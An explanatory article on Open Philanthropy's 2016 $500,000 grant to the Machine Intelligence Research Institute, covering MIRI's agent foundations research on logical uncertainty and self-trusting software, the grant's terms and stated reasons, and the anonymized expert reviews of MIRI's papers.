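# Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

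## The grant, the funder and the grantee

In August 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker in the United States, awarded $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's staff worked on mathematical problems that they thought people had to solve before anyone could safely build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans. Open Philanthropy had first reviewed some of MIRI's recent research unusually thoroughly. Most of the reviewers found the work unimpressive, and the funder concluded that the research programme had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other work it might support. It still made the grant. It also published a long explanation, partly because it expected other donors to want a frank assessment of an organisation that many people had found hard to judge.

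### MIRI before the grant

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to prepare humanity for machines more intelligent than people. As Open Philanthropy understood the history, for several years the institute mainly described and publicized the problems of AI safety. Its staff wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit.

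Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January 2013. By then the institute had also handed its training courses in rational thinking to another nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left it with "a singular focus on research". In MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), a note on the launch of its new website, the staff described the change as a move away from "movement-building". Luke Muehlhauser was executive director at the time; Nate Soares succeeded him in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

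When Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research, the institute was sixteen years old but had done technical research full time for only about three years, and most of its researchers were fairly recent hires. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in $1.6 million. For 2016 it projected expenses of $1.8–2 million and revenue of $1.6–2 million, not counting any money from Open Philanthropy. It held $2.4–2.6 million in reserve, enough for more than a year at that rate of spending.

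In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research programme, on safety problems in systems descended from the machine learning of the day, in which programs learn from data. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which introduced the programme's written agenda that July, described a roughly even split of the institute's time between the new programme and the old. All the work that Open Philanthropy reviewed came from the old programme.

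### Agent foundations and logical uncertainty

The older programme, agent foundations, is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should work, done in the hope of making advanced AI understandable and safe. An agent here is any system that forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue goals. In *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI said it favoured approaches transparent enough for people to understand why a system behaves as it does.

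Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They began from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. The first challenge produced the most problems that they thought researchers could work on immediately. They called that part of the agenda highly reliable agent design.

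Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory because testing has limits. They cited an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that evolves designs through variation and selection) to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that used the tracks of a circuit board to pick up and amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers, a solution nobody had thought to rule out. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a system more intelligent than people could find far stranger solutions, with catastrophic results, and that good behaviour in tests would be poor assurance against this. They wanted a formal understanding of what problem such a system should solve and why a given design would solve it. Researchers can start defining the problem immediately, but they can't explain why a design works until somebody has one.

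Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an analogy. A computer cannot build the full tree of possible games because it is far too large. But they argued that nobody could have good grounds for trusting a practical shortcut in a chess program without first understanding the game as a tree of moves that a program searches forwards and back. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for general intelligence.

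They divided highly reliable agent design into four topics: how an agent can model a world that it is part of, what makes one decision better than another, how to reason under logical uncertainty, and how an agent can reason dependably about a successor more intelligent than itself. Four of the five pieces of work that Open Philanthropy reviewed dealt with logical uncertainty.

Yuan (2016) introduced logical uncertainty in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the digit of pi at position 10^100 (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Nobody has the computing power to find out. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits about a one in ten chance. The definition of pi already fixes the digit, so this estimate reflects the limits of their own calculation rather than any randomness in the digit.

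Ordinary probability theory has no place for that answer. Yuan set out three rules that a fully consistent ("coherent") assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements would obey:

- A trivially true statement has probability 1.
- Two logically equivalent statements have the same probability.
- For any statements A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Let B be the statement that the distant digit is a 7. A finite calculation would settle it, so the axioms of arithmetic imply either B or its negation. If they imply B, then B is equivalent to a trivial truth given those axioms, so the first two rules give it probability 1. If they imply the negation, the negation has probability 1. Taking A in the third rule to be a trivial truth gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1, so B must then have probability 0. Either way, the rules don't allow B a probability of one tenth. They describe a reasoner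 that knows every consequence of its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

Mathematicians often make sensible guesses about facts they have not proved. A mathematician who has not yet tried any divisors can reasonably estimate the chance that a large number N is prime as 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number a thousand digits long, that is roughly one in 2,300. Further thought can change such an estimate without any new observation of the world. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about facts that logic has already fixed but that would take too much computation to work out. The research problem is to say which probabilities a reasoner with limited computing power should assign, and how it should revise them.

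The problem is relevant to AI safety because it affects planning. Soares and Fallenstein described a box containing a complex machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone could have the complete blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because the mechanism is too complicated to trace. An AI system would be in much the same position whenever it considered the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. They argued that nobody could rely on the system if its reasoning in those conditions was unsound. By mid-2016 MIRI had a new result on the problem, logical induction, which it had presented to Open Philanthropy in person but had not yet written up.

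Soares and Fallenstein had deliberately chosen problems that few other people were working on, which made outside assessment harder. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's priorities were unusual and that its work often fell outside any established academic subfield, so that few people clearly had the right background to evaluate it.

### Open Philanthropy in 2016

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. According to Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, GiveWell set up a research arm in 2011 that was open to any cause, and that arm formed a partnership with the foundation Good Ventures. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, founded Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017). The partnership became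 the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

At the time of the MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy was still part of an organisation with a reputation for rigorous evidence, but it used different standards. Karnofsky described it as looking for important, neglected and tractable causes, often with the possible upside in mind, and as somewhat comfortable with "debatable judgment calls". Its staff investigated and recommended grants, and the money generally came from Good Ventures.

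Open Philanthropy had recently chosen risk from advanced AI as one of its causes. When MIRI announced its grant, it listed Open Philanthropy's earlier awards in the area to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the economist Robin Hanson and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The two organisations already knew each other well. Karnofsky had published a critique of MIRI in 2012, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had replied, and further public exchanges followed in 2013 and 2014. Open Philanthropy said its early conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk.

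### The decision and its terms

Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant mainly reflects the judgements of three people. Nick Beckstead, program officer for scientific research, led the investigation and questioned MIRI about its management, staffing and budget. Daniel Dewey, program officer for risks from advanced AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it related to safety. The third was Karnofsky, the executive director. The investigators reviewed the text but did not write it, and MIRI's staff also read it before publication.

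Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* describes the $500,000 grant as general support, meaning that MIRI could spend it on anything it does. This included the research Open Philanthropy had reviewed, as well as MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, operations and recruitment. MIRI understood the award to cover the coming year and described it as its largest grant to date, though one donor had given more. It also told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement.

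The $500,000 grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI's highest projection for 2016 expenses exceeded its lowest projection for revenue by $400,000, and its reserves would have covered that shortfall several times over. MIRI could have survived without the grant, and its staff intended to use the money for growth.

Open Philanthropy considered recommending a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. This would have brought MIRI within reach of the budget Soares wanted. He had told the investigators that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant, chiefly because of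 its reservations about agent foundations, and gave MIRI $500,000 in total.

Open Philanthropy wrote that one could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to give similar amounts to academics towards the upper end of the field, though not at the very top. It did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as theirs, but it also counted the institute's other contributions.

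Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the following year, because most of its open questions would take longer than that to settle and steady support would help MIRI plan. It would probably reassess more deeply after two years, and its published explanation gives two slightly different tests for renewal at that stage. In one passage, it said it was unlikely to keep renewing two to three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable. In another, it said it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or new benefits of some other kind. MIRI could meet the second test without any improvement in its research. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in October 2017 with $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research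 Institute General Support 2017*).

### The stated reasons and reservations

Open Philanthropy gave these reasons for paying something rather than nothing:

- It was unsure of its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did, and qualified judges were scarce. Paul Christiano, who had thought about such questions longer than the funder's other technical advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to provide it.
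- It expected the grant to increase the number of technical researchers working on AI safety and the variety of their approaches. MIRI's staff thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard methods could go wrong.
- The research might improve. The programme was young, the machine learning agenda had barely begun, and MIRI considered its unpublished result stronger than its earlier work.
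- MIRI had been early to describe the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing on it by the institute from as far back as 2001. Its advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that this record deserved some support.
- MIRI had inspired or assisted other people whose work the funder valued. It had also given substantial early support to two of Open Philanthropy's other grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Benefits of this kind were hard to predict, and more might follow.
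- MIRI shared the funder's values, in particular those of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have.
- MIRI was "shovel-ready": it already worked specifically on AI risk and could put more money to use immediately.
- Its senior staff had given a great deal of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more. It thought a participation grant appropriate, meaning a payment that compensates an organisation for the time it spends being evaluated.

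GiveWell routinely made such payments. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell — Top Charity “Participation” Grants (2015)* (2017) describes grants of $100,000 to charities that completed a first round of evaluation, agreed to publication and looked promising enough for a second round. Open Philanthropy believed MIRI had spent several times as much effort as charities usually did for those payments, but said the effort would not have justified the full $500,000.

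Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about MIRI's technical research, which was the institute's core activity. The funder had made a great deal of effort to understand the case for this research and remained unconvinced. It was also not confident that MIRI's turn to machine learning would help, since MIRI might have less to contribute where its work overlapped with that of many other researchers. MIRI had had little contact with mainstream academia, and only one of its staff, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. This troubled Open Philanthropy, whose intuition was that safety research would go best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning work.

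Open Philanthropy also found MIRI's communication often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic. It believed that MIRI had put some mainstream AI researchers off the value alignment problem, or made them reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. It mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour by staff that carried a similar risk, and thought more harm of this kind might follow.

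Reasonable people can disagree about whether Open Philanthropy was right to make the grant, given what its own review had found. The grant may have been a sound high-risk bet, spending a modest sum for a small chance of a very large benefit. A harsher view is that Open Philanthropy favoured people it already knew, and gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt where it would not have given it to a stranger with the same reviews. Or the reviews may have measured the wrong thing, in which case their low marks were weak evidence against the research.

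## What the reviewers read and what they concluded

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much progress MIRI had made on the problems it had set itself in agent foundations, and how much solving them would reduce the risks from advanced AI. It looked for answers mainly in detailed reviews of individual papers. Its technical advisors considered both questions, and it hired outside academics to help with the first.

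### How the review worked

MIRI chose five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues
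- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor
- the result on logical induction, which MIRI later wrote up as *Logical Induction* (2016)

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to judge what one more hire would probably contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was by then advising Open Philanthropy. The selection is therefore a poor guide to MIRI's work before 2015.

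Four technical advisors served as internal reviewers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of the four written pieces had two internal reviewers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Kosoy's draft, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* each had two external reviewers. The HOL paper had only one, because Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone with the right background. That makes seven assignments for eight external reviewers, a difference Open Philanthropy doesn't explain.

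No outsider reviewed logical induction. MIRI had not written up the result, and it had asked the funder to keep it confidential while the external reviews were being arranged. Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews.

The external and internal reviewers had different instructions, which Nick Beckstead explained in an email reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). External reviewers were to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to obtain, and how much they improved the understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", which means reasoning by someone who can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Beckstead specifically left AI risk out of their task. Internal reviewers were to judge how far each result advanced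 MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and then how much more results of the same kind would help with AI risk. MIRI predicted that neither group was likely to be impressed without much longer discussions than the reviewers had time for.

Dewey's 100 hours of study were separate from these reviews and included many conversations with MIRI's staff. After all the reviews were complete, Beckstead, Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and the technical advisors met for a day to compare their impressions of the research.

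Open Philanthropy then published nine of the reviews, without names, as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Five are external and four internal, and they cover the three finished papers. Two more internal reviews of those papers are missing because one of the four advisors did not give permission. The assignments total seventeen reviews, including those of Kosoy's draft and of logical induction, so about half are public.

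### Software that checks its own successors

The HOL paper addresses a problem with programs that rewrite themselves. One internal reviewer described a simple version, in which an operating system may change its own code but must never overwrite one particular file. Before installing a new version of itself, the system could require a mathematical proof that the new version will also leave the file alone. The new version would then require the same proof for the version after it.

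For this to work, the old version has to trust the new version's proofs, and a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 makes that difficult. A consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if both versions use the same system of logic, the old version cannot prove that the new one's reasoning is sound. But Gödel's theorem does not rule out that one system could prove the consistency of a slightly different one.

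Fallenstein and Kumar used this opening in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language for which software can check every step of a proof. They built a copy of HOL inside HOL, then added the assumption that there are n inaccessible cardinals, one nested inside another, where n can be adjusted. These are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove they exist. Fallenstein and Kumar's software automatically produces theorems showing that if a statement has a proof inside the copy that assumes n of these sets, the statement is true in the outer system provided there are n + 1 of them.

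Each layer of trust therefore requires one more large set. A program that assumes ten such sets exist can trust a successor that assumes nine, which can trust a successor that assumes eight, and so on until none are left. Assuming more sets at the start allows a longer line of successors.

The external reviewer was impressed and knew of no earlier demonstration of a system that could support such a tower of reasoning to any chosen depth within a general-purpose logic that a computer can check. Specialists already knew that some kind of layering was necessary, and one earlier project had used inaccessible cardinals to provide it. The new steps were connecting the idea with self-updating software and building working machinery.

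This reviewer estimated that about 20 people worldwide had the background to begin such a project immediately. It required both knowledge of the mathematics of formal systems and skill in writing software, and few people have enough of either. Someone with both could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though planning the project took conceptual leaps that were harder to predict. The reviewer also found the paper "exceptionally well-written" and thought that further work deserved support.

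The reviewer had two reservations about the paper. Fallenstein and Kumar used self-updating programs to motivate their work but had not tried their method on one, and they seemed not to have built a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which the application would need. The approach could still fail at a realistic scale for unforeseeable reasons, and the reviewer placed it in the "high-risk-high-reward quadrant". Soares agreed and reported that Kumar was leading a follow-on project with support from the Future of Life Institute. Progress was slow because HOL itself needed more development.

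Both internal reviewers said they weren't well qualified to judge the technical merit of this work, though one thought it looked like the most impressive piece of MIRI's work they knew. Both had doubts about its usefulness because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and on evidence about their own past reliability, as people do, rather than on proofs. Such a system might never meet Gödel's obstacle. The second reviewer added that even an AI that did reason by proof would probably have easier ways around the problem. Its designers could keep adding axioms to allow any finite number of successors, or divide the system into parts and let it improve some of them within fixed limits.

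The first reviewer was less dismissive. This reviewer thought that mathematical proof had been a powerful tool in the past, that nobody understood how to apply it to systems that reason about themselves, and that somebody might work out how. The reviewer considered the paper "a meaningful step forward" if the obstacle was real, and thought that anyone who believed the matter was settled had probably not engaged seriously with the case for MIRI's view. The external and internal reviews of this paper are compatible, because one expert thought it was difficult work done well and two advisors doubted that AI safety would depend on it.

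### Patterns in statements that nobody has proved

*Inductive Coherence* is about logical uncertainty. A coherent reasoner would already be certain of the output of every calculation that ever finishes, so Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet.

They considered a machine that estimates probabilities in rounds and can take longer over each successive round. Let M_n(A) be its estimate, on round n, of the probability that statement A is true. Requiring only that the estimates eventually become coherent is too weak, because the machine could assign arbitrary numbers to a statement until it found a proof, and then switch to 1. Its estimates would be worthless before it found the proof, which is when people need them.

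Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required the machine to make use of patterns before it could prove them. Suppose that a fast program can print a list of statements. ("Fast" means that the time it takes to reach the nth statement grows no faster than some fixed power of n.) A machine is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Its estimate for a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each statement on a fast program's list provably implies the next, its estimate for the nth statement on round n settles towards a fixed value.
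- If fast programs print three lists, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, its estimates for those three statements on round n approach a total of 1.

Suppose a fast program prints a list of theorems. The first and third conditions imply that the machine's estimates for these theorems will be close to 1 not much later than the program can list them, even if their proofs are far too long for the machine to have found. To see why, let A_n be the nth theorem, and apply the third condition to A_n and two copies of a contradiction. Exactly one of these three statements is true, so the three estimates approach a total of 1. By the first condition, the estimates for the contradictions approach 0, so the estimate M_n(A_n) must approach 1.

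The paper also gives a brute-force algorithm that meets all the conditions. It draws random programs, favouring short ones, and treats what each program prints as claims about which statements are true. It keeps a program's claims unless it finds that they contradict claims it has already kept. Its estimate for a statement is the probability that the statement ends up among the claims it keeps.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent machine to assign a probability of one tenth to a very distant digit of pi being 7. The machine's probabilities respect logical relations between statements, but the definition doesn't require them to reflect how often statements of a given kind are true.

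The first external reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area and worked in a neighbouring one, but didn't find these results particularly interesting. The theorems seemed correct. The reviewer's main doubt was whether the paper's conditions were the right ones. The reviewer saw no reason why real decision-makers' estimates should follow the paper's rule for lists in which each statement implies the next, or why following it would help them.

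The paper uses the second condition to prove a result about endless lists of statements of which at most one can be true. Garrabrant and colleagues formed combined statements of the form "one of the first n is true". Each combined statement implies the next, so the second condition makes the estimates for them approach a limit. From this they derived that the estimates for the separate statements shrink towards 0, as they should when endlessly many statements share a total probability of at most 1. This gives the condition a mathematical purpose, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question of why a person or a program with a decision to make should want it.

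The same reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time is double-exponential in n. For example, 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion when n is 5 and has 309 digits when n is 10. The reviewer guessed that any other method of meeting the conditions would be about as slow, and complained that the paper did not discuss the problem. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that earlier ideal methods could not be computed at all.

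The reviewer raised three further objections. Someone who had to act early could not tell how close the current estimate was to its final value, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could work this out in general. It was unclear whether the final value would mean anything useful for a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The method also had no obvious way to take account of what a person already believed. The reviewer saw no simple change that would fix these problems.

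The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but said that the result's importance was largely subjective and that others might disagree. This reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not, and Soares conceded that the lack of such examples was a weakness. Neither external reviewer estimated how hard the paper would have been to produce.

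The one published internal review is the most detailed on safety. The reviewer agreed that faulty reasoning in a powerful AI system could be extremely dangerous, and that assigning probabilities to logical statements was a natural simplified setting for studying reasoning. But the reviewer thought that inductive coherence measured a system's strength more than its safety. A system could miss many patterns and still be safe, as long as it was suitably unsure about what it had missed. And because the definition covers only what happens in the long run, an inductively coherent system could be wrongly certain of something today, provided that enough further computation would correct it. Real systems act after a limited amount of computation, so they may act before such an error is corrected.

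This reviewer preferred research that began with existing systems. One example was work on Q-learning, a common method by which a program learns from rewards how valuable its options are. Researchers had found that it systematically overestimates those values and had developed a variant that corrects the error. In a system that reasons, the same fault might appear as overconfidence. The reviewer also thought it "very possible" that they had failed to understand MIRI's result and misjudged it.

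### Learning when the answers come later and later

*Asymptotic Convergence* approaches logical uncertainty through patterns in what a reasoner has already observed. A program that has seen the results of many small calculations might learn to predict the results of large ones. Computer scientists call this online learning, in which a learner makes a series of predictions and improves as it finds out the answers. Usually the answers arrive immediately or after a limited delay, but here the delays grow without limit because larger calculations take longer to finish.

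Garrabrant and colleagues used a game with coins to show why this matters. The learner must predict how each of a series of fair coins has fallen. It predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and gets no information about a coin until it has made every prediction about it. The penalty for each prediction is the squared error. A sensible forecaster always gives heads a probability of one half, for a penalty of 0.25 each time. The penalty is either 0 or 1 for a gambler who always gives heads a probability of 1.

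Suppose the first three coins come up tails. After 111 predictions, the gambler's total penalty is 111 and the sensible forecaster's is only 27.75. If the fourth coin comes up heads, the gambler gets no penalty for the next thousand predictions, while the sensible forecaster gets another 250, for a total of 277.75. The gambler is now well ahead, but an unlucky coin will reverse the order again. Because the lead keeps changing forever, a learner can't use total penalties to find out which forecaster to trust.

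The paper's solution is an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters by counting a prediction only if they made it after the answer to the last counted prediction had arrived. In the game, each coin then counts at most once. The average penalty per coin is 0.5 for the gambler and 0.25 for the sensible forecaster, and over many coins the difference becomes clear. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if, on some part of the sequence, one of the forecasters EvOp consults always makes the best prediction the available information allows, EvOp's predictions on that part will eventually come to match that forecaster's. This may take extraordinarily long. They wrote that to call their limits on the waiting time weak "is an understatement", and that EvOp was not a practical algorithm.

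The first external reviewer, who plainly knew the online learning literature well, found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. The most serious were in Lemma 7, an intermediate result which appears as Lemma 1 in the revised paper. It is supposed to show that bad luck can't carry the best forecaster arbitrarily far behind a rival. The proof treats each counted prediction as a bet in which the rival has no advantage, and then uses an inequality to limit how much the rival can win by chance. The reviewer raised these objections:

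- Garrabrant and colleagues had defined the quantities in each bet partly by how long the whole series of comparisons would turn out to be. That length depends on later events. The definition might therefore reveal something about the outcome of the bet, in which case the rival could have an advantage after all.
- The inequality holds for a threshold that someone fixes in advance, but the proof used one that depended on a random number of comparisons. To show why this is wrong, the reviewer imagined a threshold set equal to the winnings themselves. The winnings would then be certain to reach it, while the inequality would give a probability below 1.
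- The proof took for granted that the successive states of the comparison formed a Markov chain, meaning that each depends on the past only through the state just before it. The paper did not prove this.

The reviewer said that the next lemma had similar faults and that the proofs as written didn't establish the results. The reviewer still suspected that considerable effort would repair the proofs.

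Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI added clarifications by Jessica Taylor to the paper. The revised version explains that EvOp uses only what it has observed so far to decide whether a prediction counts, so that decision reveals nothing about the future. The revision also applies the inequality separately to each fixed number of comparisons and adds up the results, as the reviewer had suggested for the second gap. Taylor's note confirms that the states form a Markov chain. The published review predates these changes, so we can't tell from it whether the reviewer would have accepted them. As far as the record goes, the reviewer had found gaps in the proof, but nobody had shown the theorem to be false.

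The second external reviewer also asked for tighter proofs, and questioned the coin game itself. This reviewer believed that the sensible forecaster would do as well as any rival in expectation, which would remove the paper's reason for giving up the standard measure of success. The objection is right if one picks the rival before the game, because a gambler picked then has an average loss of 0.5 per prediction and the sensible forecaster beats it. But the revised paper measures performance against whichever rival turns out best after the coins have fallen. The objection is wrong by that measure, because if the learner can consult one gambler who always bets on heads and another who always bets on tails, one of them is far ahead at the end of every coin's run.

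The two outside reviewers gave very different estimates of how hard the work was. The first thought an expert such as a junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would need perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The second thought "any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity" could derive the main results in a day or two. The second estimate seems too low, because this reviewer took the main result to be only that the algorithm finishes in a finite time, whereas the theorem is that its predictions converge to the best available ones. Even so, Soares agreed with nearly all of the second review and wrote that the algorithm was fairly easy to come up with.

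The two reviewers agreed more closely about the paper's importance. The first called the results "vaguely relevant" to reasoning with limited computing power. The theorem assumes that a perfect forecaster is already available, which would not be true in practice. It also gives the learner unlimited computing power, which the reviewer found odd, and possibly self-defeating, in a paper about limited computing power. The second reviewer expected no significant work to follow from the paper.

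The first reviewer also asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that blends the forecasters' predictions, giving more weight to those with smaller past penalties. Soares answered that the coin game was designed to defeat this method. After each coin, it would put nearly all its weight on whichever gambler had just been right, even though that success doesn't help predict the next coin. This is a good answer, but the reviewer could reasonably complain that the paper hadn't discussed the method by name. The reviewer also showed that the paper had misdescribed some earlier research, which did allow for unlimited delays.

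The internal reviewer thought the result was neither very new nor very difficult. Statisticians already knew that a learner with a perfect model of its subject can cope when the cases it must predict differ from those it learned from. The paper assumes a perfect forecaster, and therefore assumes that whatever predicts short calculations well will also predict long ones well. The reviewer thought this did not address the main difficulty of logical uncertainty.

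The same reviewer considered logical uncertainty "a very interesting topic" and an obstacle to a properly principled theory of machine learning. AI systems that people understand better are probably safer, so this was already a fairly good reason to work on it. After talking to other reviewers, the reviewer added another argument in MIRI's favour. A sufficiently flexible model might contain an accurate description of the world but be too large to compute exactly, and a theory of logical uncertainty could help people judge how far to trust the approximations. The reviewer would rather build systems that tolerate mistaken models, but thought somebody should explore MIRI's approach.

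### The ratings for AI safety

Each internal review ends with an overall judgement of how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safe AI. The reviewers were to consider both how likely the work was to be relevant and how much it would matter if it was.

| Paper | Internal reviewer | Was the problem a real obstacle to safe AI? | Promise compared with other approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
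| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | First | Sceptical, but saw room for disagreement | "Fairly typical" |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Second | Probably not | "Less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | One published | Possible, but not very likely | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | One published | Not convinced, beyond the general value of principled methods | Either "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |

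None of the four ratings is better than typical. Three were based largely on forecasts about AI. Both reviewers of the HOL paper expected practical systems to reason in ways that people could not analyse by proof, and the reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* expected them to work with limited computing power and many rules of thumb. All three named circumstances in which they would be wrong. For example, the research might matter more if AI took a very different course, or if it advanced so quickly that any preparation was valuable. The reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* gave it a low rating because they thought it contributed too little technically, so a different forecast would not have raised the rating much.

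The first rating of the HOL paper is also more favourable than it sounds. The reviewer considered most AI safety research speculative and useful only under particular assumptions about the future. MIRI's assumptions seemed to them moderately less plausible than some other people's, but the case for its work was significantly stronger if those assumptions held. On balance, the reviewer rated the paper as highly as other proposals they had seen, including those submitted to the Future of Life Institute.

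### Limited progress and limited relevance

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that this agenda was less relevant to AI risk than other research it might fund. It called only its judgement about relevance "particularly tentative".

To judge MIRI's progress, the funder could draw on specialists who had checked proofs, compared the papers with earlier research and estimated how long the work would take. To judge the work's relevance, it had only its advisors, its own staff and Dewey's study, all of which relied on guesses about what kind of AI people would eventually build. The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. Some thought it could help but that progress would be difficult, and some believed that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if someone pursued them well. The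 advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind most recent advances in AI, produced a transformative system within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy did not publish its detailed reasoning for either conclusion when it announced the grant, though it said it planned to. The public reviews support the conclusion about progress fairly well for *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*. They don't support it for the HOL paper, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged as a notable exception. Open Philanthropy described the reviews of Kosoy's draft as very mixed, and reported that reviewers had found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive".

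The funder also asked its technical advisors how much the five results amounted to in total. Summarising their discussion, it compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in that time.

The comparison is an impression of a conversation, and Open Philanthropy presented it as only one way of summarising that conversation. It roughly matches the estimates in the published reviews, which suggest under a year for the HOL paper and up to about two months for *Asymptotic Convergence*, with the other three results accounting for the remaining time. But those estimates were for people with the right expertise. The external reviewer of the HOL paper thought that the world's universities could train only a few doctoral students a year for such a project,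 so an ordinary graduate student could not have done that part of the work.

The comparison also doesn't measure how productive MIRI's staff were. One to three years of a single student's work looks small for the seven people who wrote the four pieces, but some of them also had posts or studies elsewhere. The five results were also a selection from 18 months of work, and the funder had asked for a selection that favoured recent arrivals. The figure was still discouraging for a donor, because MIRI's annual spending was many times the cost of a graduate student, although that money also paid for its other work.

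Judging by these reviews, the quality of the research varied. *Asymptotic Convergence* comes closest to being weak, since its reviewers criticised its proofs, originality and usefulness. The theorems in *Inductive Coherence* seemed correct, and two of its three published reviewers praised the writing, but none of the three was convinced that its central definition mattered. The HOL paper was difficult and well executed, but it might have no bearing on AI safety. More papers of its quality would have strengthened the case that MIRI was making progress, without settling whether the work was relevant.

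Open Philanthropy later described its doubts in milder terms. When it renewed its support in 2017, it said it had been unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach relative to other research directions. It said only one thing about the quality of the work, which was that it had found it difficult to evaluate.

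## The case that it was a sound high-risk bet

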